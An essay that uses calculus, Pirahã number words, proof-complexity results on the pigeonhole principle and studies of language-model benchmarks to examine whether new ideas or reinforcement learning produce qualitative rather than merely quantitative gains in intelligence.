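This example shows what Yudkowsky meant when he called calculus "the master key to a huge set of problems". A problem that once took a mathematician of Archimedes' ability became an exercise, as did all the others of its type. Calculus doesn't provide a formula for every area, however. The area under the bell curve of statistics has no formula in terms of the standard functions, so people still have to calculate it numerically. They can use methods derived from calculus that are far more efficient than plain rectangles.

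Calculus opened up so many fields because many laws of nature describe rates of change. Physicists know how the sun's pull changes a planet's velocity from moment to moment, how quickly heat flows between two bodies at different temperatures, and how the current in a circuit responds to a change in voltage. With calculus, they can use these laws to predict things like where the planet will be or how hot a body will be next week. Developers also use calculus to train neural networks, by calculating how a small change to each of the network's adjustable numbers would affect its errors.

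### Number words and memory for quantity

An idea's effect on a mind is hard to observe when everyone available for testing learned the idea in childhood. The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, offer a rare comparison because their language seems to have no number words. Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, checked this by showing speakers spools of thread and asking how many there were, adding spools one at a time up to ten or removing them one at a time from ten. Everyone used the word *hói* for a single spool when the number was going up, but some people used it for as many as six when the number was going down. The word therefore seems to mean something like "few", and the language has no word even for "one".

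Just before these questions, the researchers had given a larger group five matching tasks. They put out spools and asked each of 14 adults to put out the same number of balloons. Only nine of the adults took part in the last task.

| How the researchers showed the spools | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| In an even line, with the balloons alongside | 54 of 56 |
| In a line with irregular gaps | 50 of 56 |
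| In a line at right angles to the balloons | 24 of 56 |
| In a line, then hidden behind a folder | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped one by one into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 |

The Pirahã participants did very well when they could put one balloon next to each spool, and much worse when they had to keep track of the quantity across space or time. In the harder tasks their errors grew with the number of spools, as expected if they were estimating. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words are a "cognitive technology" for remembering and comparing exact quantities. They reasoned that the words don't create the idea of an exact quantity, since the Pirahã clearly understood that one balloon too many was wrong.

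An earlier study by Peter Gordon had found errors even in the easiest task, which suggested the stronger conclusion that people without number words can't conceive of exact quantities. Frank and colleagues suspected that his materials caused the errors, because he had used batteries on an uneven surface and they may have rolled. According to Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon*, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene expressed disbelief at the new results, and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke pointed to possible experimental biases. The sample was small, everyone came from one village, and the easy tasks always came first. The Pirahã also differ from most experimental subjects in much more than vocabulary, including how much practice they have with tasks like these.

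A second experiment addresses that last problem by preventing people who can count from counting. Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008), in *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, found that English speakers who can't count during the task match quantities much as the Pirahã do. This is good evidence that the words themselves make the difference. It also shows that the gain depends on being able to use the technique at the time, since a lifetime of counting hadn't given the English speakers a better memory for quantity without it.

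The study offers evidence both for and against a qualitative gain. Someone who can count to eight and remember the word "eight" can retain the exact number, which careful looking alone doesn't seem to allow, because a mental image of eight spools fades or blurs into an image of seven. But the rest of the mind appears to be unchanged. Frank and colleagues describe the effect as compression, in which a short word replaces a complex and unreliable perception.

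### New definitions and the length of proofs

Mathematicians have proved that a compressed description can sometimes do what no realistic amount of extra speed could. The best-studied example concerns pigeons.

The pigeonhole principle states that if *n* + 1 pigeons sit in *n* holes, at least two must share a hole. People find this obvious, but it must be put in simpler terms for a computer. Let *x*ₚₕ be true if pigeon *p* is in hole *h*. One set of statements requires every pigeon to be in some hole, and another rules out any two pigeons sharing a hole. The task is to prove that these statements can't all be true.

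A method called resolution does this with a single rule. From "A or B" and "not A, or C", it derives "B or C". For example, if Ann is in Paris or Rome, and either Ann isn't in Paris or Bob is in Oslo, then Ann is in Rome or Bob is in Oslo. The computer keeps applying the rule until it reaches a contradiction.

*The intractability of resolution* (Haken, 1985) proved that the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of holes, so resolution is impractical for large numbers of pigeons. (The list of starting statements also grows, roughly with the cube of the number of holes. Relative to the length of that list, Haken's bound is "superpolynomial" (Cook and Pitassi, 1990, *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*), and later researchers proved exponential bounds.) *Resolution Proofs of Generalized Pigeonhole Principles* (Buss and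 Turán, 1988) showed that the proofs are still exponentially long when extra pigeons make the principle more obvious, for example when there are twice as many pigeons as holes.

Haken's theorem is about the shortest proof that exists, so it applies no matter how cleverly a computer searches. A much faster machine can handle only a few more pigeons, as with the lock whose settings doubled with every added switch.

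Nine years earlier, Stephen Cook had already found a way around the problem, in *A short proof of the pigeon hole principle using extended resolution*. Extended resolution keeps the same rule but also lets the prover define new terms. Cook's idea can be followed with four pigeons and three holes:

1. Suppose that no two pigeons share a hole.
2. Remove the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, move it into the hole that the removed pigeon left empty.
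3. There are now three pigeons in two holes, and still no two share.
4. Do the same again, which leaves two pigeons in one hole without sharing. This is impossible, so the supposition was false.

To express step 2, Cook defined a new variable for each remaining pigeon and hole. If the pigeons are numbered from 0 to *n* and the holes from 1 to *n*, the definition is

*x*′ₚₕ = *x*ₚₕ or (*x*ₙₕ and *x*ₚₙ)

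In words, pigeon *p* is in hole *h* after the move if it was there already, or if it was in the last hole and the last pigeon was in hole *h*.

The new variables add no information, since each is shorthand for its definition. But each definition uses three variables from the previous round, so the full expressions roughly triple in length every round. With 100 holes, a variable from the last round would stand for an expression with about 10⁴⁷ occurrences of the original variables. That is too long for anyone to write out, but the proof can use the variable's name instead.

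Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022), in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, calculated exact lengths for such proofs, counting each added statement as one step. Cook's proof takes 26,169,100 steps for 100 holes, and its length grows with the fourth power of the number of holes. Grosof and colleagues used further definitions to express "at most one pigeon per hole" more compactly, which cut the proof to 2,456,527 steps and the growth to the third power. They also tested two leading automatic solvers, CaDiCaL and Kissat, which in effect search only for resolution proofs of this problem. The solvers' proofs grew exponentially, and beyond ten holes they were far longer than both handmade proofs. With seven holes or fewer, however, CaDiCaL produced the shortest known proof. Defining a new concept adds steps, and on a small problem these may outnumber the steps it saves.

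This is strong evidence that a new concept can help more than speed, but resolution is a very restricted way to reason. Every line of a resolution proof has to be a list of simple statements joined by "or". Logic textbooks usually teach a more flexible kind of system, called a Frege system, in which a line can be any logical formula. *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* (Buss, 1987) showed that Frege systems have reasonably short proofs of the principle without new definitions. Grosof and colleagues also mention a proof system with a more powerful rule that handles the principle well without new variables. So a richer language or a better rule of inference can work in place of a new definition, although these also change how the system reasons rather than how fast it runs.

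Nobody knows whether definitions ever give an enormous advantage over a full textbook proof system. According to *Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* (2026), "extended Frege" systems formalise the practice of naming large formulas to shorten proofs. Showing that the names are essential would require finding statements that are easy to prove with them and very hard to prove without them. But nobody has proved that any family of statements needs very long proofs in an ordinary Frege system, which lacks such names. *Exponential Gaps Between Intuitionistic Linear Extended Frege Systems* (2026) still described this as a major open problem in September 2026.

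There is firmer evidence about lemmas, the intermediate results that mathematicians prove once and then reuse. *Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* reports that removing either of two rules from a standard system of logic makes some proofs exponentially longer. One rule, called "cut", lets a proof use lemmas. The other lets it use the same assumption more than once.

### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Kurt Gödel had announced a more extreme result in 1936. It compares ordinary arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers, with a stronger system that also deals with sets of whole numbers, and then with still stronger systems above that. Moving up one level makes some new statements provable. Gödel's theorem is about statements that were provable already. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many statements for which

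shortest proof in the weaker system > *f*(shortest proof in the stronger system)

For example, if *f*(*l*) is 10 to the power *l*, some theorem with a 1,000-line proof in the stronger system has no proof shorter than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ lines in the weaker one. A faster-growing *f* makes the gap larger.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* sketches why this is true. For every number *m*, one can construct a statement φ(*m*) that means "φ(*m*) has no proof in ordinary arithmetic shorter than *f*(*m*)". If φ(*m*) were false, it would have a short proof, and arithmetic would have proved something false. So φ(*m*) is true, and any proof of it in arithmetic has to be long. Such a proof exists, because one can check all the shorter candidates one by one. The stronger system can define truth for statements of arithmetic and use that concept to give a single proof that φ(*m*) holds for every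 *m*, from which each individual case follows in one more step.

Gödel published the theorem without a proof. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) recounts that Andrzej Mostowski and others later proved versions that measure a proof's length in symbols. In 1994, Buss gave the first full proof of Gödel's original version, which measures length in steps.

The gap is far larger than in the pigeonhole case, but Gödel's stronger system makes new assumptions that people have to accept before they can use the shorter proofs, whereas Cook's definitions are abbreviations that anyone could unpack in principle. The statements in Gödel's argument are also artificial, and the theorem doesn't establish how often a similar gap affects questions that mathematicians care about.

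Gödel seems to have thought that choosing assumptions was a special part of a mathematician's work. In his 1956 letter on the search for proofs, he considered it quite possible that a machine could take over all the mental work of answering yes-or-no questions, though in a footnote he made an exception for "the setting up of axioms".

### The objection that an idea is only knowledge

If Isaac Newton sat a modern university exam in electromagnetism, an average physics student would easily beat him, but few people would conclude that the student was more intelligent. The student has had better teaching, and the same could be said of everyone who uses place value, calculus or Cook's definitions. On this view, learning an idea lets a mind do more without making it more intelligent.

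The AI researcher François Chollet has given the most careful version of the distinction behind this objection. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled. Put very roughly,

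intelligence ≈ skill gained at new and difficult tasks / (prior knowledge + experience)

Skill is only an output. A developer could make a chess program as skilled as they liked by giving it a vast library of openings or having it play a billion practice games, without making it any better at learning something else. Chollet calls the resulting program a "skill program". The intelligent system is whatever produced it, such as the procedure for training networks on new games.

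By this definition, the skill a student gains from calculus seems to come from prior knowledge rather than greater intelligence. The student can find more areas than Archimedes could, but has also received more prior knowledge, so both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction have grown.

In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, as Chollet defines it, but grants that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Chollet meant his definition to be a practical basis for tests and doesn't present it as the only valid one. But even people who accept it have reason to doubt that all ideas count as knowledge rather than as part of intelligence.

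### Ideas that speed up later learning

Chollet divides what a mind starts with into several kinds. A fair test has to control for knowledge about the world, such as the expectation that objects don't vanish. But he writes that assumptions about how to learn, such as the expectation that events have causes, "*are* intelligence". He admits in a footnote that the boundary between the two is subjective, because knowledge helps people acquire skills. His example is the brain's machinery for navigation, which could count as either.

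Bayes' rule, from the 2014 list, falls more clearly on the learning side of this boundary than calculus does. It is a formula for how much evidence should change a belief. Suppose one person in 100 has a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 9 of them test positive, while 99 of the 990 healthy people also test positive. The chance of illness after a positive test is therefore 9 in 108, or about 8%, although many people assume that someone who tests positive is probably ill. Someone who knows the rule draws a better conclusion from the same evidence, which is very close to what Chollet means by efficiency.

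Calculus can also pass the test if it helps with enough later subjects. In an invented example, calculus takes 200 hours to learn and cuts the time needed for each of several other subjects from 150 hours to 90. Learning three of those subjects takes 470 hours with calculus and 450 without, but learning ten takes 1,100 hours with it and 1,500 without. So even when we count all the hours spent learning calculus as experience, it can raise the skill a person gains per hour. A defender of the objection could answer that this makes calculus a good item on the syllabus but does not change the student's own ability. That answer is fair if the question is how people compare with each other, since they could all take the same course, but it is less convincing if the question is whether the student learns faster than before.

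Some ideas also widen the range of things a person can learn. Chollet lists several tasks that human minds handle badly, including multiplying ten-digit numbers and packing shapes in four or more dimensions. Place value and a sheet of paper reduce the multiplication to 100 products of single digits. Coordinates similarly reduce some problems in four-dimensional geometry to arithmetic. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but a teenager can calculate that if its sides have length 1, the distance between its opposite corners is √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2.

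AI systems' results on ARC-AGI-3 offer some related evidence. This test, the latest in a series based on Chollet's definition, presents unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose goal the player has to work out. In March 2026 people could solve all of the puzzles, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 later raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model translated puzzles into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, which researchers hadn't seen a model do before. Algebra is acquired knowledge, and here it seems to have helped a system learn something new. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, which ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, credited to stronger logical reasoning.

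A later result shows how much a system's learning can depend on what it has already worked out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when it could also reuse its earlier reasoning. The second run used a lower reasoning setting and cost less. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%. The difference between Astra's two scores makes it harder to separate acquired knowledge from the ability to learn, though it isn't a pure case of an idea speeding up learning, because keeping earlier reasoning is a matter of memory.

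### One mind or a civilisation

The member who drew up the 2014 list was thinking about collective intelligence and considered a single human's intelligence an unhelpful unit. This makes the list easier to defend, because the objection that ideas are only knowledge is weaker when applied to a civilisation than to a person.

When a student learns calculus from a teacher, it is natural to count it as something added from outside. If we treat civilisation as the learner, though, it worked out calculus from its own experience and then used it to learn mechanics, heat and electricity more quickly. Chollet's formal description of an intelligent system allows for this, since the system updates itself after each attempt at a task. By his definition, a civilisation becomes more intelligent when its own discoveries help it learn more quickly from the same amount of experience.

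It is difficult to measure how much of the improvement came from ideas, because Europe after Newton also had more people, money and printed books, all of which would have sped up discovery to some extent. Chollet accepts that pooling people over time and supporting them with external resources makes humanity more general than any individual, but he calls the increase incremental and says it falls short of universality.

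The two kinds of gain are also stored in different places. A baby born 5,000 years ago and raised today would presumably learn place value and calculus at school like anyone else, because its brain would be much the same as a modern baby's. A modern baby raised 5,000 years ago would learn neither. The stock of ideas that a society can pass on has improved, and each person has to spend years learning their share.

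## New abilities or higher scores

When a student learns calculus, a teacher can tell roughly when it happened and what the student can now do. People who follow AI usually see less, often only the percentage of test questions that each new model answers correctly. If that score rises sharply, the model may have gained an ability that earlier models lacked. Or it may have improved steadily at something earlier models could already do a little, on a test that makes steady progress look sudden.

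### Rankings and distances

If everyone agreed on which of any two AI systems was more intelligent, they could rank all the systems, which is an ordinal measurement. They would know that system C is ahead of B and B is ahead of A, but not whether the gap between C and B is larger than the gap between B and A. Comparing the gaps requires a cardinal measurement, like those we have for height and weight. Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even an agreed ranking wouldn't settle the size of the gaps, and that far fewer people recognise this problem than the problem of defining intelligence.

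His example is chess. A player's Elo rating predicts results against other rated players. Ignoring draws,

odds of winning = 10^(rating lead / 400)

so every extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Suppose a chess program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year.

| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
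| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The same progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in the odds, while the chance of winning hardly changes after year 4. All three scales are valid. Ord notes that people sometimes contrast the linear progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere, a difference that may come from the choice of scale. Progress in reliability also looks different on different scales. If a system stops making mistakes, its average time between failures becomes infinite, while its percentage of correct answers rises only slightly, to 100%.

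A claim that an ability rose suddenly is therefore mostly a claim about the distances between scores. Changing the scale can make the same rise look gradual or steep. It can't change the order of the systems, and a smooth change of scale can't create or remove a real break in the curve. But detecting a real break requires many closely spaced measurements, and developers train only a few sizes of large model.

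### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, published by Jason Wei and colleagues in 2022, defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from smaller models. Its examples included arithmetic with several digits, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, according to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026). On such tasks, models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved rapidly. Other researchers worried that dangerous abilities might appear just as suddenly.

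Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They showed that some of the jumps disappeared when they replaced all-or-nothing scores with scores that gave partial credit. A problem whose answer takes 20 steps, all of which have to be right, shows why. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the accuracy per step raised to the 20th power.

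| Accuracy per step | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model that improves steadily from 80% to 95% per step seems to go from hopeless to fairly capable.

One of the best-known jumps shows the same effect. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the scores of three models at adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If every answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right or wrong independently (which is only roughly true, because of carrying), these scores correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits correct. The models are also unevenly spaced in size. The second is about twice the size of the first, and the third is more than 13 times the size of the second. For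 each doubling in size, the percentage of correct answers rose three times as fast between the second and third models as between the first and second, but the percentage of correct digits rose somewhat more slowly.

So the jump in addition scores could well reflect steady progress. But Schaeffer and colleagues' argument covers only some of the abilities on Wei's list, and later studies have questioned how far it generalises. It also doesn't make all-or-nothing scores wrong. A program with one bad line may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid, so someone who needs a 20-step answer gets far more from the better model. The argument most weakens the claim that the jump was unpredictable, since anyone who had tracked the accuracy per step could have predicted the rise.

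Other researchers have suggested that larger models are better at following instructions and at learning from examples in the question. If so, an ability may seem to appear when a model becomes able to use the test's instructions or examples.

### Evidence from inside the network

A score can also rise smoothly while the abilities behind it change suddenly. One hypothesis is that a language model learns a huge number of separate skills, each abruptly, and the average of so many small jumps looks like a smooth curve. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found such abrupt changes in individual abilities. Their timing was partly random and could differ between models of the same size trained from different random starting settings. The researchers could also bring out an ability early by altering a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer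 that move information between words.

This is better evidence of a specific change than any curve of scores, because it identifies the parts responsible. It also makes "lacking an ability" harder to define, because if changing a few parts produces the ability, the rest of the network must already have been in place.

Krakauer and colleagues want evidence of this internal kind before anyone uses the word "emergent". In physics, a property emerges when a simpler description of a system becomes possible. Engineers can predict how water flows from quantities such as pressure and total mass, without following every molecule. By analogy, a network would have to perform a task well and also have formed a useful simplification inside itself. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

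- Adding more components gives the system a new internal organisation.
- The organisation changes abruptly, as when water freezes.
- The network works with a compressed version of its data.
- It discovers a small set of building blocks, a kind of alphabet, from which it can rebuild the rest.
- What it learns for one task also works on others.

A sudden jump in a score doesn't meet this standard. For example, a half-written program may do nothing until somebody adds the final loop, and then work perfectly, but nothing has emerged. The comparison with freezing water is also loose, because temperature is a single number, whereas "scale" covers both the size of a network and the text it learns from, and a larger body of text may contain more worked sums.

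One of the more promising examples is a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, which nobody had described to it. But another study concluded that the representation was closer to a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose legal moves.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes a similar standard, under which an ability is emergent if large models use a "qualitatively different" mechanism from small ones. This standard rightly focuses on mechanisms, but researchers still have to decide what counts as qualitatively different.

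Krakauer and colleagues also separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they describe as doing more with less. A calculator has many capabilities but can't adapt one of them into another, while physicists have applied the inverse square law to gravity, electric charge and sound. In 2025, Krakauer and colleagues thought that language models had shown emergent capability at best. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the comparison with a calculator now looks weak. But we can't tell from a correct proof whether the network found it with a few general ideas or a vast number of special ones.

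The standard is reasonable for a scientific term, but it is stricter than the one we apply to people. We accept that a child can read without inspecting the child's brain. For most purposes we want to know what a system can now do, and we have to test it to find out.

### Counting attempts

A single test can mislead, because language models choose their words partly at random and may fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Researchers therefore often report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

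pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. It would look incapable on an ordinary test, although it solves the problem fairly regularly.

In practice nobody knows *p*. Researchers collect *n* answers to each problem, count the correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of *k* of them would include a correct one. If one of four answers is correct, a random pair includes it half the time. Researchers then average the results over all problems in the test.

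Researchers could use this measure to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models to reason. A model tries problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of answer that were correct. If training gives the model new abilities, the trained model should beat the original however many attempts each gets. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the original should catch up as the number of attempts grows.

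### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better when each model had only a few attempts at a problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then usually moved ahead. The table below shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 821 mathematics problems that it hadn't trained on.

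| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model's success rate on a single attempt nearly tripled, but the range of problems it could solve at all shrank slightly. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 contest questions, the original model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the original had not solved. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, raised results at every number of attempts.

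Lucky guessing doesn't seem to explain the finding. It is a concern because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who knew no mathematics and made 1,024 random guesses at a question would have a 64% chance of getting it right at least once. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME questions that the model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, and the pattern was similar on the remaining 18. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 school-level problems they checked and for 5 of the 6 AIME problems, though these samples are small. The programming results showed the same pattern as the mathematics, and guessing almost never produces a program that passes a series of tests.

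Later studies have mostly agreed. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), more questions lost a correct solution after reinforcement learning than gained one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised the single-attempt score of a larger model, Qwen3-14B, by 2.1 percentage points but reduced its score with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model normally got wrong before training and right afterwards. Even before this training, the model solved each one within 64 attempts. The study also concluded that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

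The most detailed breakdown comes from Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, who compared 20 trained models with the models they started from. These starting models already reasoned at length, and Yang divided each gain on physics and mathematics problems into three parts:

- finishing, which means giving an answer before the allowance of text runs out
- reliability, which means being right more often among finished answers
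- reach, which means solving problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse

Subtracting the reverse removes much of the effect of luck. A model with a 10% chance on each attempt fails eight times in a row 43% of the time, so even two identical models would each seem to solve problems that the other couldn't.

Finishing accounted for 82% of the change when the allowance was tight, and reliability accounted for most of the gain when it was generous. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. For 121 of these, the starting model got 56 more attempts and solved 87. Further checks confirmed only 5 of the 144 as problems that the starting model got wrong every time.

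### Studies that report new abilities

In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning does add abilities if it continues for long enough. Their method, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), made its clearest gains on tasks where the original model did badly, such as two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. Yang's comparison included a later version, ProRL v2, trained for 3,000 steps. When its output was limited to the length used in training, its gain in physics came from finishing within that limit, but it also produced two of the five new solutions that held up.

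*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. It introduces DELTA, a set of programming tasks designed to test this question. Some of the tasks come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers made up new puzzles and a new language for writing solutions, so no model could have seen either before. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a certain sequence of colours.

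Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in this family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning couldn't help, because it has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. Sun and colleagues therefore first gave partial credit for each test that a factory passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still solved fewer than 1% of puzzles. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and it eventually solved all of them.

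The abruptness proves little, because this score was also all-or-nothing. The difference between the start and the end is much harder to explain away. The original model failed 12,800 times in a row, so its average chance of success is unlikely to have been above about 0.02% per attempt. Calling the result improved reliability would mean saying that the model could already do something it did less than once in 4,000 attempts.

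The same method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never produced a complete solution. In a separate experiment, the model learned to write simulations of bouncing balls. Its success at combining skills it had practised separately, such as moving containers and gravity, rose from near zero to 60–70%. Its success stayed near zero on cases that needed a new approach, such as a ball whose path repeats perfectly.

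Several studies from 2026 also report new abilities, but with weaker evidence:

- *KARL* (2026) trained a model to carry out tasks over many steps. The best of its two attempts beat the best of sixteen from the original model, GLM 4.5 Air. This is a large gain, but in Yue and colleagues' experiments the original models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up.
- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised scores with both 1 and 32 attempts when it came directly after a model's initial training. If the model studied worked solutions first, the score with 32 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues also skipped the worked solutions in their mathematics experiments and still saw the original models catch up, so 32 attempts may be too few to settle the matter.
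- *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a new training method on another 4-billion-parameter model. The result solved three AIME 2025 problems that neither the original model nor a conventionally trained one had solved. The original model also rated the successful solutions as very unlikely, which is a useful extra check, but three problems are very few.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a plausible way to reconcile these results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning improved scores with 128 attempts only if the initial training had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. Contest mathematics usually fails the first condition, because the initial training already includes so much of it. The Manufactoria puzzles were designed to meet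 it, and partial credit let the model make progress on problems that would otherwise have been too hard.

### How far guessing can go

All these comparisons depend on how many attempts the researchers allow. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as *k* grows, pass@*k* approaches the share of problems on which a model has any chance of success. A model that can produce any string of words has some chance on every problem, so with enough attempts it would solve them all, and by this measure no training could add an ability.

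But "enough" attempts can be an absurdly large number. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers that are 100 tokens long. A model that finds a valid solution of that length within 256 attempts must already have been trained in a way that made the solution enormously more likely than chance. Yue and colleagues' results therefore show that the original models had learned a great deal about these problems, but not that reinforcement learning can never add an ability. The Manufactoria result is good evidence that it sometimes does.

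The number of attempts plays the same role as the budget in the definition of reach. Saying that a model "could already solve" a problem means little without specifying how many attempts it gets. It also matters whether anyone can recognise the right answer. Researchers have an answer key, but someone with an unsolved problem may be unable to pick the one good solution out of 256. For that person, a higher score on a single attempt may determine whether they get an answer at all.

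*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping *k* between 2 and 32, because more attempts mostly give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck. This limit reduces the effect of guessing but can hide how a model would do with more attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* instead proposes reporting the share of problems that a model solves with at least a given probability. Suppose one model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance on every problem. Both score 50% on a single attempt. With ten attempts, the first still scores 50% and the second scores 99.9%. If we count only problems that a model solves at least nine times in ten, the first scores 50% and the second scores zero, so neither model is simply more able than the other.

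For a short problem, it is fair to call better reliability a quantitative gain, because extra attempts can make up for poor reliability. This is much less fair for a long problem. With the accuracy per step from the earlier example, the average number of attempts needed for one fully correct answer is as follows.

| Steps in the answer | At 80% per step | At 95% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87 | 3 |
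| 100 | 4.9 billion | 169 |

The less reliable model needs about 31 times as many attempts for a 20-step answer and about 29 million times as many for a 100-step one. No fixed multiple of attempts is enough for every answer length, so the improvement meets the strict test for a qualitative gain, even though the more reliable model may not have learned any new ideas.

That result assumes that nobody can tell whether an answer is right until it is complete. If someone can check every step, the less reliable model only has to repeat the steps it gets wrong. For a 100-step answer it needs about 125 attempts at individual steps, compared with about 105 for the better model, so the gain is quantitative again. Bostrom expected quality to matter most on problems whose parts can't be checked one at a time, and this calculation supports him. The same increase in reliability could be a qualitative gain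 when a system plans a long project, where mistakes may take months to show. In formal mathematics, where software can check each line, it could be only a modest reduction in the number of attempts, although a valid line may still not help complete the proof.

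## Whether an advance in one field counts

OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but it can't do the job of a video editor. For that reason the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, calls it a narrow intelligence, although it does almost everything far better than the earlier model GPT-3. If a system can improve at almost everything and still be narrow, the word needs some care. An advance may be narrow in any of these ways:

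- It comes from one field. Researchers invented the transformer to beat the best translation systems of the time.
- It helps with one field. A new chess opening is no use to anyone who doesn't play chess.
- It belongs to a system with few skills. A heart monitor may use the fast Fourier transform, but the monitor does only one job.

None of these implies the others. The transformer came from work on translation and now helps to write programs and generate images. The fast Fourier transform has many uses, even if a heart monitor that relies on it has few. A doctor with a broad education can still learn something as narrow as a chess opening.

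In the 2023 exchange, the commenter who disagreed with Cannell thought that many mathematical ideas seem narrow but are still qualitative gains, because they unlock a wide range of abilities. Such ideas seem narrow because they come from one field, but the unlocking definition depends on which fields they help.

### Size and breadth

Breadth is how many kinds of problem a gain helps with, and size is how much it helps with each. Any combination is possible.

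| | Helps with many kinds of problem | Helps with few |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain | The transformer | A program that goes from beginner to champion at Go |
| Small gain | A good night's sleep | Memorising one more chess opening |

Whether a large gain in one task matters more than a small gain in many depends on the work. If a job consists of 100 kinds of task that all take equally long, making one kind a thousand times faster saves just under 1% of the worker's time, while making every kind 10% faster saves about 9%. But a specialist who does only the kind that became a thousand times faster could finish a 2,000-hour working year in two hours.

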